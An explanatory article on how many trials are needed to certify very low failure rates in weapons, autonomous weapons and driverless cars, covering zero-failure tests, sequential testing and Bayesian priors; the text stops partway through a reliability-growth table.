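# How much testing it takes to certify a very low failure rate in a weapon, and why operational experience is the limit

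## What does it mean to certify a weapon's failure rate?

A weapon's failure rate is the probability that it fails in a single use, in an hour of operation, or over some other unit, and the figure is meaningful only with that unit. Certifying the rate means formally accepting, on evidence, that it is below the maximum a requirement allows. Armed forces set such limits for munitions, and aviation authorities set them for airliners.

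*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) splits the problem into three parts: specifying the level of dependability a system must reach, building a system that reaches it, and validating the system, which means gaining confidence that it has reached that level. A weapon may in fact fail less than once in a million uses, but it can't be certified at that rate if nobody has a way to show it.

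### How weapons fail

A weapon can fail by not working, as when a missile's motor does not light or a shell lands without exploding. A munition that fails to explode as intended and stays dangerous on the ground is a dud, and it may kill someone years later. A weapon can also go off too early, in the depot, on the truck or just after it leaves the barrel. Preventing that is one job of the fuze, the device that sets off the warhead at the target. Conference slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, list two duties for the fuze, to keep the munition safe from the stockpile onwards and to initiate the warhead on detecting the target. These duties conflict because every lock that prevents accidental arming is another part that can stick when it should open.

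Duds and early explosions are fairly easy to recognise. Somebody can walk the range afterwards and count the unexploded shells without knowing what the gunner intended. But intent matters when the weapon works perfectly and hits the wrong target. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, calls this an unintended engagement, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. Fratricide, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces, is one kind of unintended engagement.

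The problem is worst for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy drone, which has attacked radar emitters since the early 1990s, as arguably an early example. The newer Russian V2U drone reportedly finds, chooses and attacks targets with no operator involved. Governments have not settled which weapons count as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons in international forums, and in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the American directive on autonomous weapons.

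Whether a weapon attacks autonomously can depend on policy alone. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A good record earned while a person vetoes bad targets is weak evidence of how the same drone would perform without the veto.

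Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon against enemy radars in a valley, and it destroys one beside a clinic. Somebody had approved the class of target, but nobody had looked at this radar, so it is unclear whether the commander intended the strike. To score the attack as a success or a failure, an investigator has to reconstruct the commander's intent and then judge whether the damage to the clinic was excessive. Two investigators could agree on all the physical facts and still score the attack differently. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would keep the test of intent.

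The directive also defines failure very broadly, covering jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations as well as malfunctions and coding errors, so the rate depends partly on what the enemy does. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. A weapon that avoided unintended engagements by never firing would not meet that definition.

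That trade-off makes a rate of wrongful attacks hard to interpret on its own. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the example of a Doppler radar, which detects moving objects, searching for slow vehicles. Wind can trigger false alarms even when the radar works correctly. Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but also true detections. Someone has to choose which mix of errors is preferable in the field, and a low rate of wrongful attacks may only reflect a choice to miss many valid targets.

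It is also unclear what should count as one failure. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and action selection, any of which can go wrong. A weapon that fires on a bus may have classified the bus as an armoured vehicle, or it may have classified the bus correctly and miscalculated where it would be when the missile arrived. These errors look identical from outside, so without a record of the machine's internal states, a tester cannot tell whether two bad attacks came from the same fault or different ones.

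### Failures per what?

The right unit for a failure rate depends on what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure per demand for one that acts only in an emergency, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. For flight-control electronics, they think a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour, because the danger is highest at take-off and landing.

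The same requirement for the same computer can give very different numbers depending on whether the failure probability is stated per mission, per hour or per input. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion (10⁻⁹). That is one in ten billion per hour. The computer takes in ten sets of sensor readings a second, or 360,000 over the mission, so the permitted probability per input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

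For a weapon that has to tell friend from foe, it often makes more sense to measure the failure rate per encounter with a friendly than per shot or per hour. Suppose an air-defence battery wrongly engages one in every 10,000 friendly aircraft that come within its view. If one friendly aircraft passes each hour, the battery makes this mistake once in 10,000 hours on average. If a hundred pass each hour, it does so once in 100 hours. Its hourly failure rate is a hundred times higher, even though the weapon hasn't changed, because its exposure, the number of occasions on which it could fail, has grown.

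Even a failure rate per aircraft seen is an average over easy and hard cases, so it holds only for a particular operational profile. This profile is the mix of situations the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Sparrow and colleagues expect that testers of autonomous systems will usually not know this mix, "even in the absence of an adversary".

### Some real thresholds

Governments' written thresholds span seven orders of magnitude. One of the loosest is the limit of one dud in a hundred that US policy has used for submunitions, the small bomblets that a cluster munition scatters. The fuze limits in the table come from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, the American safety standard for fuzes. The department has since issued *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017).

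| Failure | Threshold | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster submunition becomes a dud | 1 in 100 | per submunition |
| A fuze arms after launch but before the munition is a safe distance away | 1 in 1,000 | per fuze |
| A fuze arms or functions before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | per fuze |
| A system in an airliner fails catastrophically | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | per flight hour |

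The rows are not directly comparable, again because their units differ. The fuze limit of one in a million covers the whole period from manufacture until someone starts the arming sequence. If a fuze spends twenty years in storage, or about 175,000 hours, the limit is roughly six in a trillion per hour, which is far stricter than the figure for airliners.

Requiring a failure rate as low as one in a billion per flight hour is reasonable because a fleet flies so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider 1,000 aircraft over a life of 30 years. Their result implies that each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, so the fleet accumulates about 100 million hours. At one failure in a billion hours, the probability of at least one such failure in the fleet is about 0.1. At one in ten million, the expected number of failures is about ten.

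That is the risk from one critical system, and an airliner has many. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit from a target for all of an aircraft's systems together. Aircraft systems had caused roughly four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the objective became less than one. The derivation assumes, as a round guess, that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the target, or one in a billion per hour. This agrees fairly well with the verbal definition in European guidance, reproduced by the training firm Sassofia (2024), that an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of a type.

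The same multiplication applies to weapons. Ten thousand submunitions that exactly meet the limit of one in a hundred will leave about 100 duds. An army that owns ten million fuzes, each with a failure rate of one in a million, should expect about ten of them to arm or function before anyone starts the arming sequence. How low a threshold needs to be depends on how many chances there are to fail, how much harm each failure does, and what else the designers are trying to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against the system's own faults.

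The table has no row for unintended engagements. The Department of Defense requires testing to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of such an engagement but does not give a number.

### Two kinds of test

Before a weapon enters service, most of the evidence about its failure rate comes from trials. The maker and the programme office carry out developmental testing while the design is still changing. In later operational testing, ordinary trained users operate production-standard equipment in conditions as close to the field as the testers can manage. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains that even then, testers simulate the effects of offensive weapons. The trials are also short.

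Systems tend to look more reliable in developmental tests than in operational ones. The National Research Council presents a comparison of 44 large Army systems from 1995 to 2004 that had both kinds of test results, and describes the operational estimates of reliability as generally considerably lower than those from late developmental tests. It suggests several causes. Developmental testers use highly trained operators, who often know the sequence of events in advance. The testers also tend to leave out the enemy's systems and countermeasures, and they only simulate some functions. The comparison used versions of mean time between failures, so it measures how often equipment breaks down and has no direct bearing on how often a weapon picks the wrong target. Still, testing without an enemy and with a scripted sequence of events seems likely to overstate the reliability of a target-selecting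 weapon at least as much as that of a truck.

Operational testing also differs from operational experience, which is the record of a system in real use. An operational test runs a handful of prototypes through chosen scenarios over a few weeks or months. The National Research Council warns that some reliability problems may well not appear until after deployment, so it recommends that the Pentagon track performance in the field.

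### What a confidence level means

Any test can mislead by luck. Butler and Finelli name the two possible errors: rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. The second is more worrying in a weapon. A weapon that fails on average once in every 100 shots will get through ten shots without a failure about nine times in ten, so ten clean shots are hardly any evidence that the true rate is lower than one in 100.

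A confidence level limits the chance of passing a test through this kind of luck. Having 95% confidence that a failure rate is below some bound means that a system worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The ten shots without a failure give only about 10% confidence that the rate is below one in 100. More shots without a failure raise the confidence, and a stricter bound requires more shots for the same confidence.

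Certifying a failure rate with 95% confidence means that a weapon with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the weapon is good enough. That chance also depends on how likely the weapon was to be bad before the test, which has to be estimated from other evidence.

A complete statistical requirement therefore contains both a rate and a confidence level. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) gives an example from the draft of the revised fuze standard. For the initiator, the component that turns electrical energy into the first small explosion, the draft defines a level of electrical stimulus at which the probability of setting it off is 0.005, at 95% confidence. Testers can establish a figure like that by firing initiators on a bench. The limit of one in a million for the whole fuze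 has no confidence level. Under Department of Defense rules, the maker calculates that rate and verifies it "to the extent practical by test and analysis".

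## How many failure-free trials does a given threshold need?

The simplest way to certify a failure rate is to fire the weapon many times and accept it only if it never fails. The number of trials this zero-failure test needs follows from a few lines of algebra.

Let p be the threshold, the highest failure rate that the requirement allows, and let n be the number of trials. A weapon that fails at exactly the rate p gets through a single trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it gets through all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse weapon has a smaller chance. To have confidence C that the true rate is below p, the testers must choose n large enough that the chance of a lucky pass is at most 1 − C:

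(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Both logarithms are negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a threshold of one failure in 100 shots at 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −2.996 and ln(0.99) is about −0.01005. Their ratio is 298.1, so the weapon must fire 299 shots without a failure. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the test takes about 3/p trials at 95% confidence, about 2.3/p at 90%, and about 4.6/p at 99%.

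| Threshold | Trials at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 2.3 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The number of trials depends far more on the threshold than on the confidence level. Going from 90% to 99% confidence doubles the number of trials, but making the threshold ten times stricter multiplies the number by ten. Roltsch (2025) notes in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* that testers often accept 80% confidence as a compromise between cost and risk. Even at 80%, a threshold of one in 100 would take 161 failure-free trials.

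A trial is one occasion on which the failure could occur, as defined by the threshold. If an air-defence battery is limited to one wrongful engagement per 10,000 friendly aircraft in view, each of those aircraft is a trial, and the battery would have to encounter about 30,000 of them without engaging any to show that it meets the limit.

### What the shots cost

If each test firing of a missile costs $4 million, the 299 firings needed for a threshold of one in 100 cost about $1.2 billion. Testing to a threshold of one in 1,000 costs about $12 billion, and testing to one in a million costs about $12 trillion.

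Besides money, the supply of missiles limits testing, because each firing uses one up. *Pershing II Follow-On Test* (Willard, 1984) deals with an American ballistic missile that the Army test-fired every year from a stock it did not replenish.

### Good weapons often fail the test

A zero-failure test often rejects weapons that meet the requirement. In the 299-shot test, a weapon that fails on average once in 200 shots, half the permitted rate, passes with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. A weapon with a tenth of the permitted rate passes only about 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a weapon needs a failure rate of about one in 5,800, nearly 60 times lower than the permitted rate.

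So a failure in such a test is weak evidence that the weapon is worse than the threshold. Testers can be more forgiving and permit a failure or two, but then they need more shots for the same confidence. With one permitted failure, the chance of a lucky pass is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Bringing this down to 5% takes about 4.7/p trials. With two permitted failures, it takes about 6.3/p. For a threshold of one in 100, again at 95% confidence and 4 million dollars a shot, the options are:

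| Failures permitted | Shots | Cost | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | At a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | $1.2 billion | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | $1.9 billion | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | $2.5 billion | 39% | 97% |

The extra shots help the excellent weapon a lot, but they do much less for the weapon with half the allowed failure rate, which still fails the 628-shot test most of the time.

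Buyers can ease this problem by stating two figures, the minimum reliability they will accept and the higher reliability they want. The further apart the figures are, the easier it is to tell a good system from a bad one. Roltsch finds that, with a 20% risk of error on each side, the test is at least 40% shorter when the desired time between failures is three times the minimum than when it is twice the minimum. But the manufacturer then has to build a system that runs three times as long between failures as the buyer needs.

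### Tests that would take centuries

For the strictest thresholds, the calendar rules out testing even if money does not. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test their flight computer if it just meets its limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one in 10 billion hours. Running many copies at once shortens the wait for the first failure:

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
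|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that a test can rarely use more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive. Even the 114 years for 10,000 copies would be too short for a sound decision, because one failure provides very little evidence about the underlying rate. They also design a test with a 5% risk of rejecting a computer that meets the requirement and a 1% risk of accepting one that is ten times worse. This test runs until the third failure, which would take 342 years on average with 10,000 copies. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would need about 30 billion computer-hours, which is also about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

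Testers may be able to run the trials faster than real life. That does not help with the flight computer, since testing each set of sensor readings takes about as long as using it. But if a system with the same requirement received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait for the first failure would be about 1.3 years on a single copy, according to Butler and Finelli.

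This looks promising for a weapon that makes only a few targeting decisions a day, but the testers would need some 400 million realistic inputs and the right answer to each. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than computing it.

Driverless cars have a much looser threshold than airliners but face the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, used American human drivers as the benchmark. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/p rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, though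 driverless fleets have covered far more since.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would on average have three fatalities in 275 million miles, so it would pass this test only 5% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also consider how far the cars must drive to measure their fatality rate when some people do die. If x people die, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

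Showing that the cars are better than people can take even longer. If their true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, about 5 billion miles of driving would give only an even chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. An 80% chance would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving. If the cars were only 5% better, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

These figures matter for any argument that a machine should choose targets because it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Showing that a machine is modestly better than soldiers would take far more trials than a zero-failure test against the soldiers' own error rate. The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American road fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the rate that self-driving cars have to beat changes over time. Nobody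 counts soldiers' encounters with civilians as carefully as governments count miles driven, so the benchmark for weapons is probably much less certain.

Common failures are easier to test for. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The hundred self-driving cars could show that they match that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. Testing can therefore establish a system's rate of minor accidents long before its rate of fatal ones.

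### Stopping early

A test of fixed length wastes shots if the answer is clear halfway through. In a sequential test, testers look at the results after every trial and decide whether to accept the weapon, reject it or fire again. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War. Testers calculate how probable the results so far would be if the weapon were bad, and divide this by how probable they would be if it were good. They accept the weapon once the ratio falls below a lower limit and reject it once the ratio rises above an upper limit.

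A 2005 guide from the Department of Defense's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC) gives an example in which testers run devices for 20 hours each. A device survives with probability 0.905 if its type is good and 0.819 if its type is bad. The testers accept a 12.8% risk of rejecting a good type and the same risk of accepting a bad one. They track the probability of the results if the type is bad, divided by their probability if it is good. Each survival multiplies this ratio by about 0.9, and each failure multiplies it by about 1.9. The testers accept the type when the ratio falls below 0.147, which takes 20 survivals if no device fails. Each failure adds six or seven to the number of survivals needed.

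A sequential test that relies on the trials alone, whatever its stopping rule, cannot accept a weapon after fewer failure-free trials than the zero-failure formula requires. Suppose a rule accepted any weapon that fired 200 shots without failing. A weapon that fails once in 100 shots would pass 13% of the time, which exceeds the 5% limit on lucky passes. Sequential testing instead saves shots in the longer tests that permit some failures, and on weapons that are obviously bad.

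In Willard's report, the statistician Michael Woodroofe considers a plan to fire 12 Pershing II missiles a year and raise the alarm if four or more fail, with an illustrative failure limit of 15%. A sequential version with nearly the same error rates needs only seven to nine firings on average. It can stop after six successes, but six successes give only 75% confidence that the failure rate is below 21%. Both versions are quite lenient, since a missile that fails 40% of the time would pass more than a fifth of the time.

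The Army had to set missiles aside before it knew how the tests would go, so it could not plan on the full reduction from sequential testing. Testing 12 missiles a year for ten years would take 120. Woodroofe calculated that with sequential testing, the chance of needing more than 105 was at most about 5%. The Army preferred to fire the missiles in batches of three, which would add roughly six to ten missiles to the ten-year stock.

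More recently, Roltsch reported that several methods, one of them sequential, shorten tests by 40% to 60%. In one comparison, a test must show with 80% confidence that an IT system runs for at least 500 hours between critical failures. The ordinary test, which permits one failure, takes 1,497 hours. A test that combines two rounds of data takes 805 hours. The sequential test takes from 526 to 1,926 hours, so it may take longer than the ordinary test if the system's reliability is middling.

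The sequential test's figure of 526 hours is below the 805 hours that the zero-failure formula requires at 80% confidence because the sequential test starts from the testers' existing estimate of the system's reliability. All the shorter methods that Roltsch compares are Bayesian, meaning they combine new results with earlier estimates or data, so their shorter test times are only as trustworthy as that earlier information.

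Even if the savings are real, they don't change the order of magnitude. Cutting 3 million trials by 60% leaves 1.2 million. At 4 million dollars per trial, the cost falls from about 12 trillion dollars to about 5 trillion. A method would have to eliminate 99.9% of the trials to make a threshold of one in a million as cheap to test as one in 1,000.

### When the formula's number is too low

The Pentagon has been asking how much testing is enough since at least 1994, when military testers held a symposium titled *How Much Testing is Enough?* Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019) reviewed the following 25 years in a paper of the same name and concluded that no single approach can answer the question. They rated progress on testing artificial intelligence and autonomous systems as "minimal", and observed that testers handle statistical risk well but find other kinds of risk hard to define.

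The zero-failure formula covers only statistical risk, the risk that a weapon with too high a failure rate passes by chance. It assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate is constant, that the weapon stays the same throughout, that the conditions are realistic, and that the testers notice every failure. If any of these assumptions is false, 299 trials without a failure may be much weaker evidence than they seem.

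Trials on a test range can easily fail to be independent, for example because they share the same weather. If one day in 100 is foggy, a missile that works perfectly in clear air and always fails in fog has a failure rate of one in 100 over the year. Testers who fire ten missiles a day for 30 days have 300 shots but only 30 samples of the weather. The chance that none of those days is foggy, and so that the missile passes, is about 74%, while the formula, which assumes independent trials, gives at most 5%.

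Testers can run many copies for a short time instead of one copy for a long time only if the failure rate is constant. Running 10,000 computers for a year equals running one for 10,000 years only if an old computer is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Software doesn't wear out, but errors can build up while it runs. Roltsch cites the Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in February 1991. A programming error made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer it ran, and it had been running for over 100 hours. Any number of one-hour trials could have missed this fault. Butler and Finelli assume a constant rate to keep their calculation simple, and note that a changing rate would require even more testing, because testers would have to measure it separately at each point in the mission.

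The weapon also has to stay the same throughout the test. If a missile fails on its 250th shot and engineers redesign the faulty part, the earlier shots tested a different missile, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. This is a serious problem for software, since a repair can introduce new faults. A weapon with monthly software updates would have to complete about 100 trials a day to finish a test for a failure rate of one in 1,000 before the next update.

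Unrealistic test conditions can make the number of trials irrelevant. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object one time in ten when the enemy uses decoys, and never otherwise. If the enemy uses decoys in a tenth of engagements, the wartime failure rate is one in 100, but the weapon would pass a test of a million shots on a range without decoys.

Finally, the testers have to recognise failures. If they notice only half of them, a weapon that fails once in 100 shots looks like one that fails once in 200, and it takes 598 shots with no observed failure to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 100. Testers are most likely to miss unintended engagements, because scoring them depends on the operator's intent.

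## How far can prior knowledge and a record of fixes reduce the number?

The zero-failure formula leaves out what engineers knew about a weapon before the first shot, such as how well similar weapons had worked. It also leaves out the record of earlier versions, because the count returns to zero whenever someone repairs a fault. Engineers can include the earlier knowledge by using Bayesian statistics, and the record of repairs by using reliability growth models.

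### Updating a belief about a failure rate

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, the probabilities they hold before seeing any results, and revises it as results come in. Suppose a new missile has either a good design that fails once in 1,000 shots or a bad one that fails once in 100, and the testers think the two equally likely. A shot succeeds with probability 0.999 if the design is good and 0.99 if it is bad, so each success multiplies the odds that the design is good by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After 100 successes in a row, the odds have risen from even to about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. Reaching 95% takes 326 in a row. A failure is ten times as likely with the bad design, so it divides the odds by ten, and the missile needs another 255 successes to make up for it.

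Unlike a classical confidence level, this 95% is the probability that the design is good. But the number of shots depends heavily on the starting point:

| Probability of a good design before the test | Successes needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |

At $4 million a shot, testers who start at 90% spend almost a billion dollars less than testers who start at 50%. That saving is justified only if they have good reasons for starting at 90%.

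### An even chance of lasting as long again

A real failure rate can take any value, so a full prior is a curve over all possible rates. Littlewood and Strigini use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. Roughly speaking, the prior carries the same weight as having already seen a failures in b hours. If the system then fails x times in a test of t₀ hours, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + t₀, and the expected failure rate moves from a/b to (a + x)/(b + t₀). After a test with no failures, the probability that the system runs for a further t hours without failing is:

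((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

Littlewood and Strigini represent an observer who knows almost nothing by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, which means setting a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), which equals one half when t equals t₀. So a system that has run for a time without failure has only an even chance of running as long again without failing.

The chance of running without a failure is much lower over periods far longer than the test. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, an observer must already have seen 19,000 hours without a failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion.

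Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic. Another common way to express ignorance is the Jeffreys prior, which puts relatively more weight on failure rates near zero, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out. For driverless cars with no fatalities, it cuts the distance needed to show that they match human drivers, at the 95% level, from 275 million miles to about 176 million. The choice between two supposedly neutral priors changes the answer by about a third, although neither contains any information about the car.

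An observer with good reasons to trust the developers would start with some confidence in the system. Littlewood and Strigini ask what such an observer must already believe in order to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that meets this condition, the observer starts the test already giving the system a 45.8% chance of lasting that long, and the test raises the figure by about four percentage points. Under another, the starting figure is 49.9%, and the test adds almost nothing.

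### Taking the least favourable prior

An assessor who draws a full curve also has to specify more than they know. They may have reason to be 90% sure that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, yet have no view on whether one in 20,000 is more likely than one in 50,000. If the test produces few failures or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on the parts of the curve that the assessor made up.

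Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a partial belief that the assessor can defend. Of all the priors consistent with that belief, it uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to driverless cars. The assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal g, a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor also assumes that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

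If the car drives n miles without a fatality, the least favourable prior places the whole probability θ exactly at the goal. It places the rest only just above p, the bound that the assessor wants to establish. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test, so the bad car that is hardest to rule out is one that barely misses the bound. The assessor's confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then:

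θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the same calculation as for the missile, with the goal in place of the good design and the bound in place of the bad one. If the prior confidence in the goal is θ, raising it to 95% takes n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − g) fatality-free miles. Zhao and colleagues find that with 90% prior confidence, the car needs 69 million fatality-free miles to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. With 10%, it needs 476 million, compared with 275 million for the classical test. Starting from 50%, the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as the classical figure.

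When the assessor starts out 90% confident, the saving comes from that prior confidence rather than from a better test. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a fatality, so the drive alone is weak evidence, but it only has to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%.

No amount of driving will then support a bound stricter than the goal. The assessor has said that the car probably meets the goal, but has given no reason to think that it does better. The car's rate may be exactly at the goal, which is above any stricter bound. The least favourable prior therefore gives the stricter claim a probability of zero, and Bayesian updating can't raise it because it works by multiplying the prior probability. Bounds slightly looser than the goal can be supported, but only with a great deal of driving. For a bound 1% above the goal,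 the formula gives about 690 billion miles, compared with about 27 billion for the classical test.

A single death can also cancel the advantage of prior confidence. Suppose the assessor with 90% prior confidence wants to show that the rate is below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. With no deaths, about 190 million miles are enough. With one death, Zhao and colleagues find that it takes 3.9 billion, more than three times the 1.15 billion needed with a flat prior. The least favourable prior now places the 90% on a nearly perfect car, which would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car belongs to the bad 10%.

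More recent work confirms that the exact shape of the prior can greatly affect how much testing is needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered a claim that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a flat prior, supporting the claim takes 4,602 demands without failure. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gave to three ranges of failure rate, and used the least favourable prior consistent with them. The requirement rose to 46,861. An assessor who could defend the three probabilities, but not the exact prior, would need about ten times as much testing.

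The level of detail in the failure records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes. An assessor with the same prior who knows that the failure was a false alarm may never regain it, because the prior allows for good monitors that never raise false alarms, and the failure shows that this monitor is not one of them. Leaving out the type of failure therefore makes the claim more optimistic. A weapon's log that doesn't separate wrongful attacks from missed targets would have the same effect.

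### Where could 90% confidence come from?

One source of prior knowledge is the track record of similar systems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest asking what fraction of systems that passed the same kind of verification later proved free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, an observer who started out knowing nothing about the method's reliability should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight uses, that probability is 90%.

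But each of those eight has to be a demonstrated success. Showing with 95% classical confidence that even one earlier car met a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion miles of driving without a fatality. A prior built this way would need far more operational experience than the test it was meant to shorten. The new system also has to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. They ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, and if so, how similar.

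A more promising source of prior confidence is a simple safety mechanism that overrides the learned software. Engineers can't check a neural network against its requirements line by line, but they may be able to check a small conventional program that brings a car to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues think such subsystems could justify strong prior confidence, provided they are enough to prevent accidents. Weapons can have them too, for example a lock that prevents firing outside a set area or after a set time. Such a lock could support a strong claim that the weapon never attacks outside the area. It would not stop the weapon from mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle inside the area, because noticing that mistake takes the same kind of perception that failed.

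Experts can also state a probability after reviewing the tests, the design and the developers' competence. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal procedures for this, like those used in the NUREG-1150 assessments of nuclear risk. These make the judgement transparent and reduce bias, but they cannot establish that 90% is correct. If experts could reasonably defend either 90% or 50%, the driverless car needs 69 million miles with the first figure and 273 million with the second. Simulated trials may also strengthen the prior, though *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the simulator's accuracy then needs its own statistical evidence. Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2019 that justifying strong enough priors for driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem".

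Assessors can use a weaker prior if they claim less. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for airliners. A successful type may make more than 100 million flights, while flight tests before certification supply perhaps 1,000. Regulators could ask for confidence in only the first six months of service with a small fleet, rather than in the whole service life. If nothing goes wrong, those flights become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from a mistaken prior, but it still depends on collecting operational experience. It also suits an airliner that flies every day much better than a missile that may sit in a depot for years.

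### Extrapolating from repairs

Developers usually run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. If the repairs work, the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these gaps and extrapolates it, so that developers can estimate the reliability of the latest version without restarting the count of tests.

Littlewood and Strigini applied one such model to a military-style example, the testing of a command and control system. After various numbers of failures, it gave these estimates of the mean time to the next one, in the same units as the testing time:

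| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
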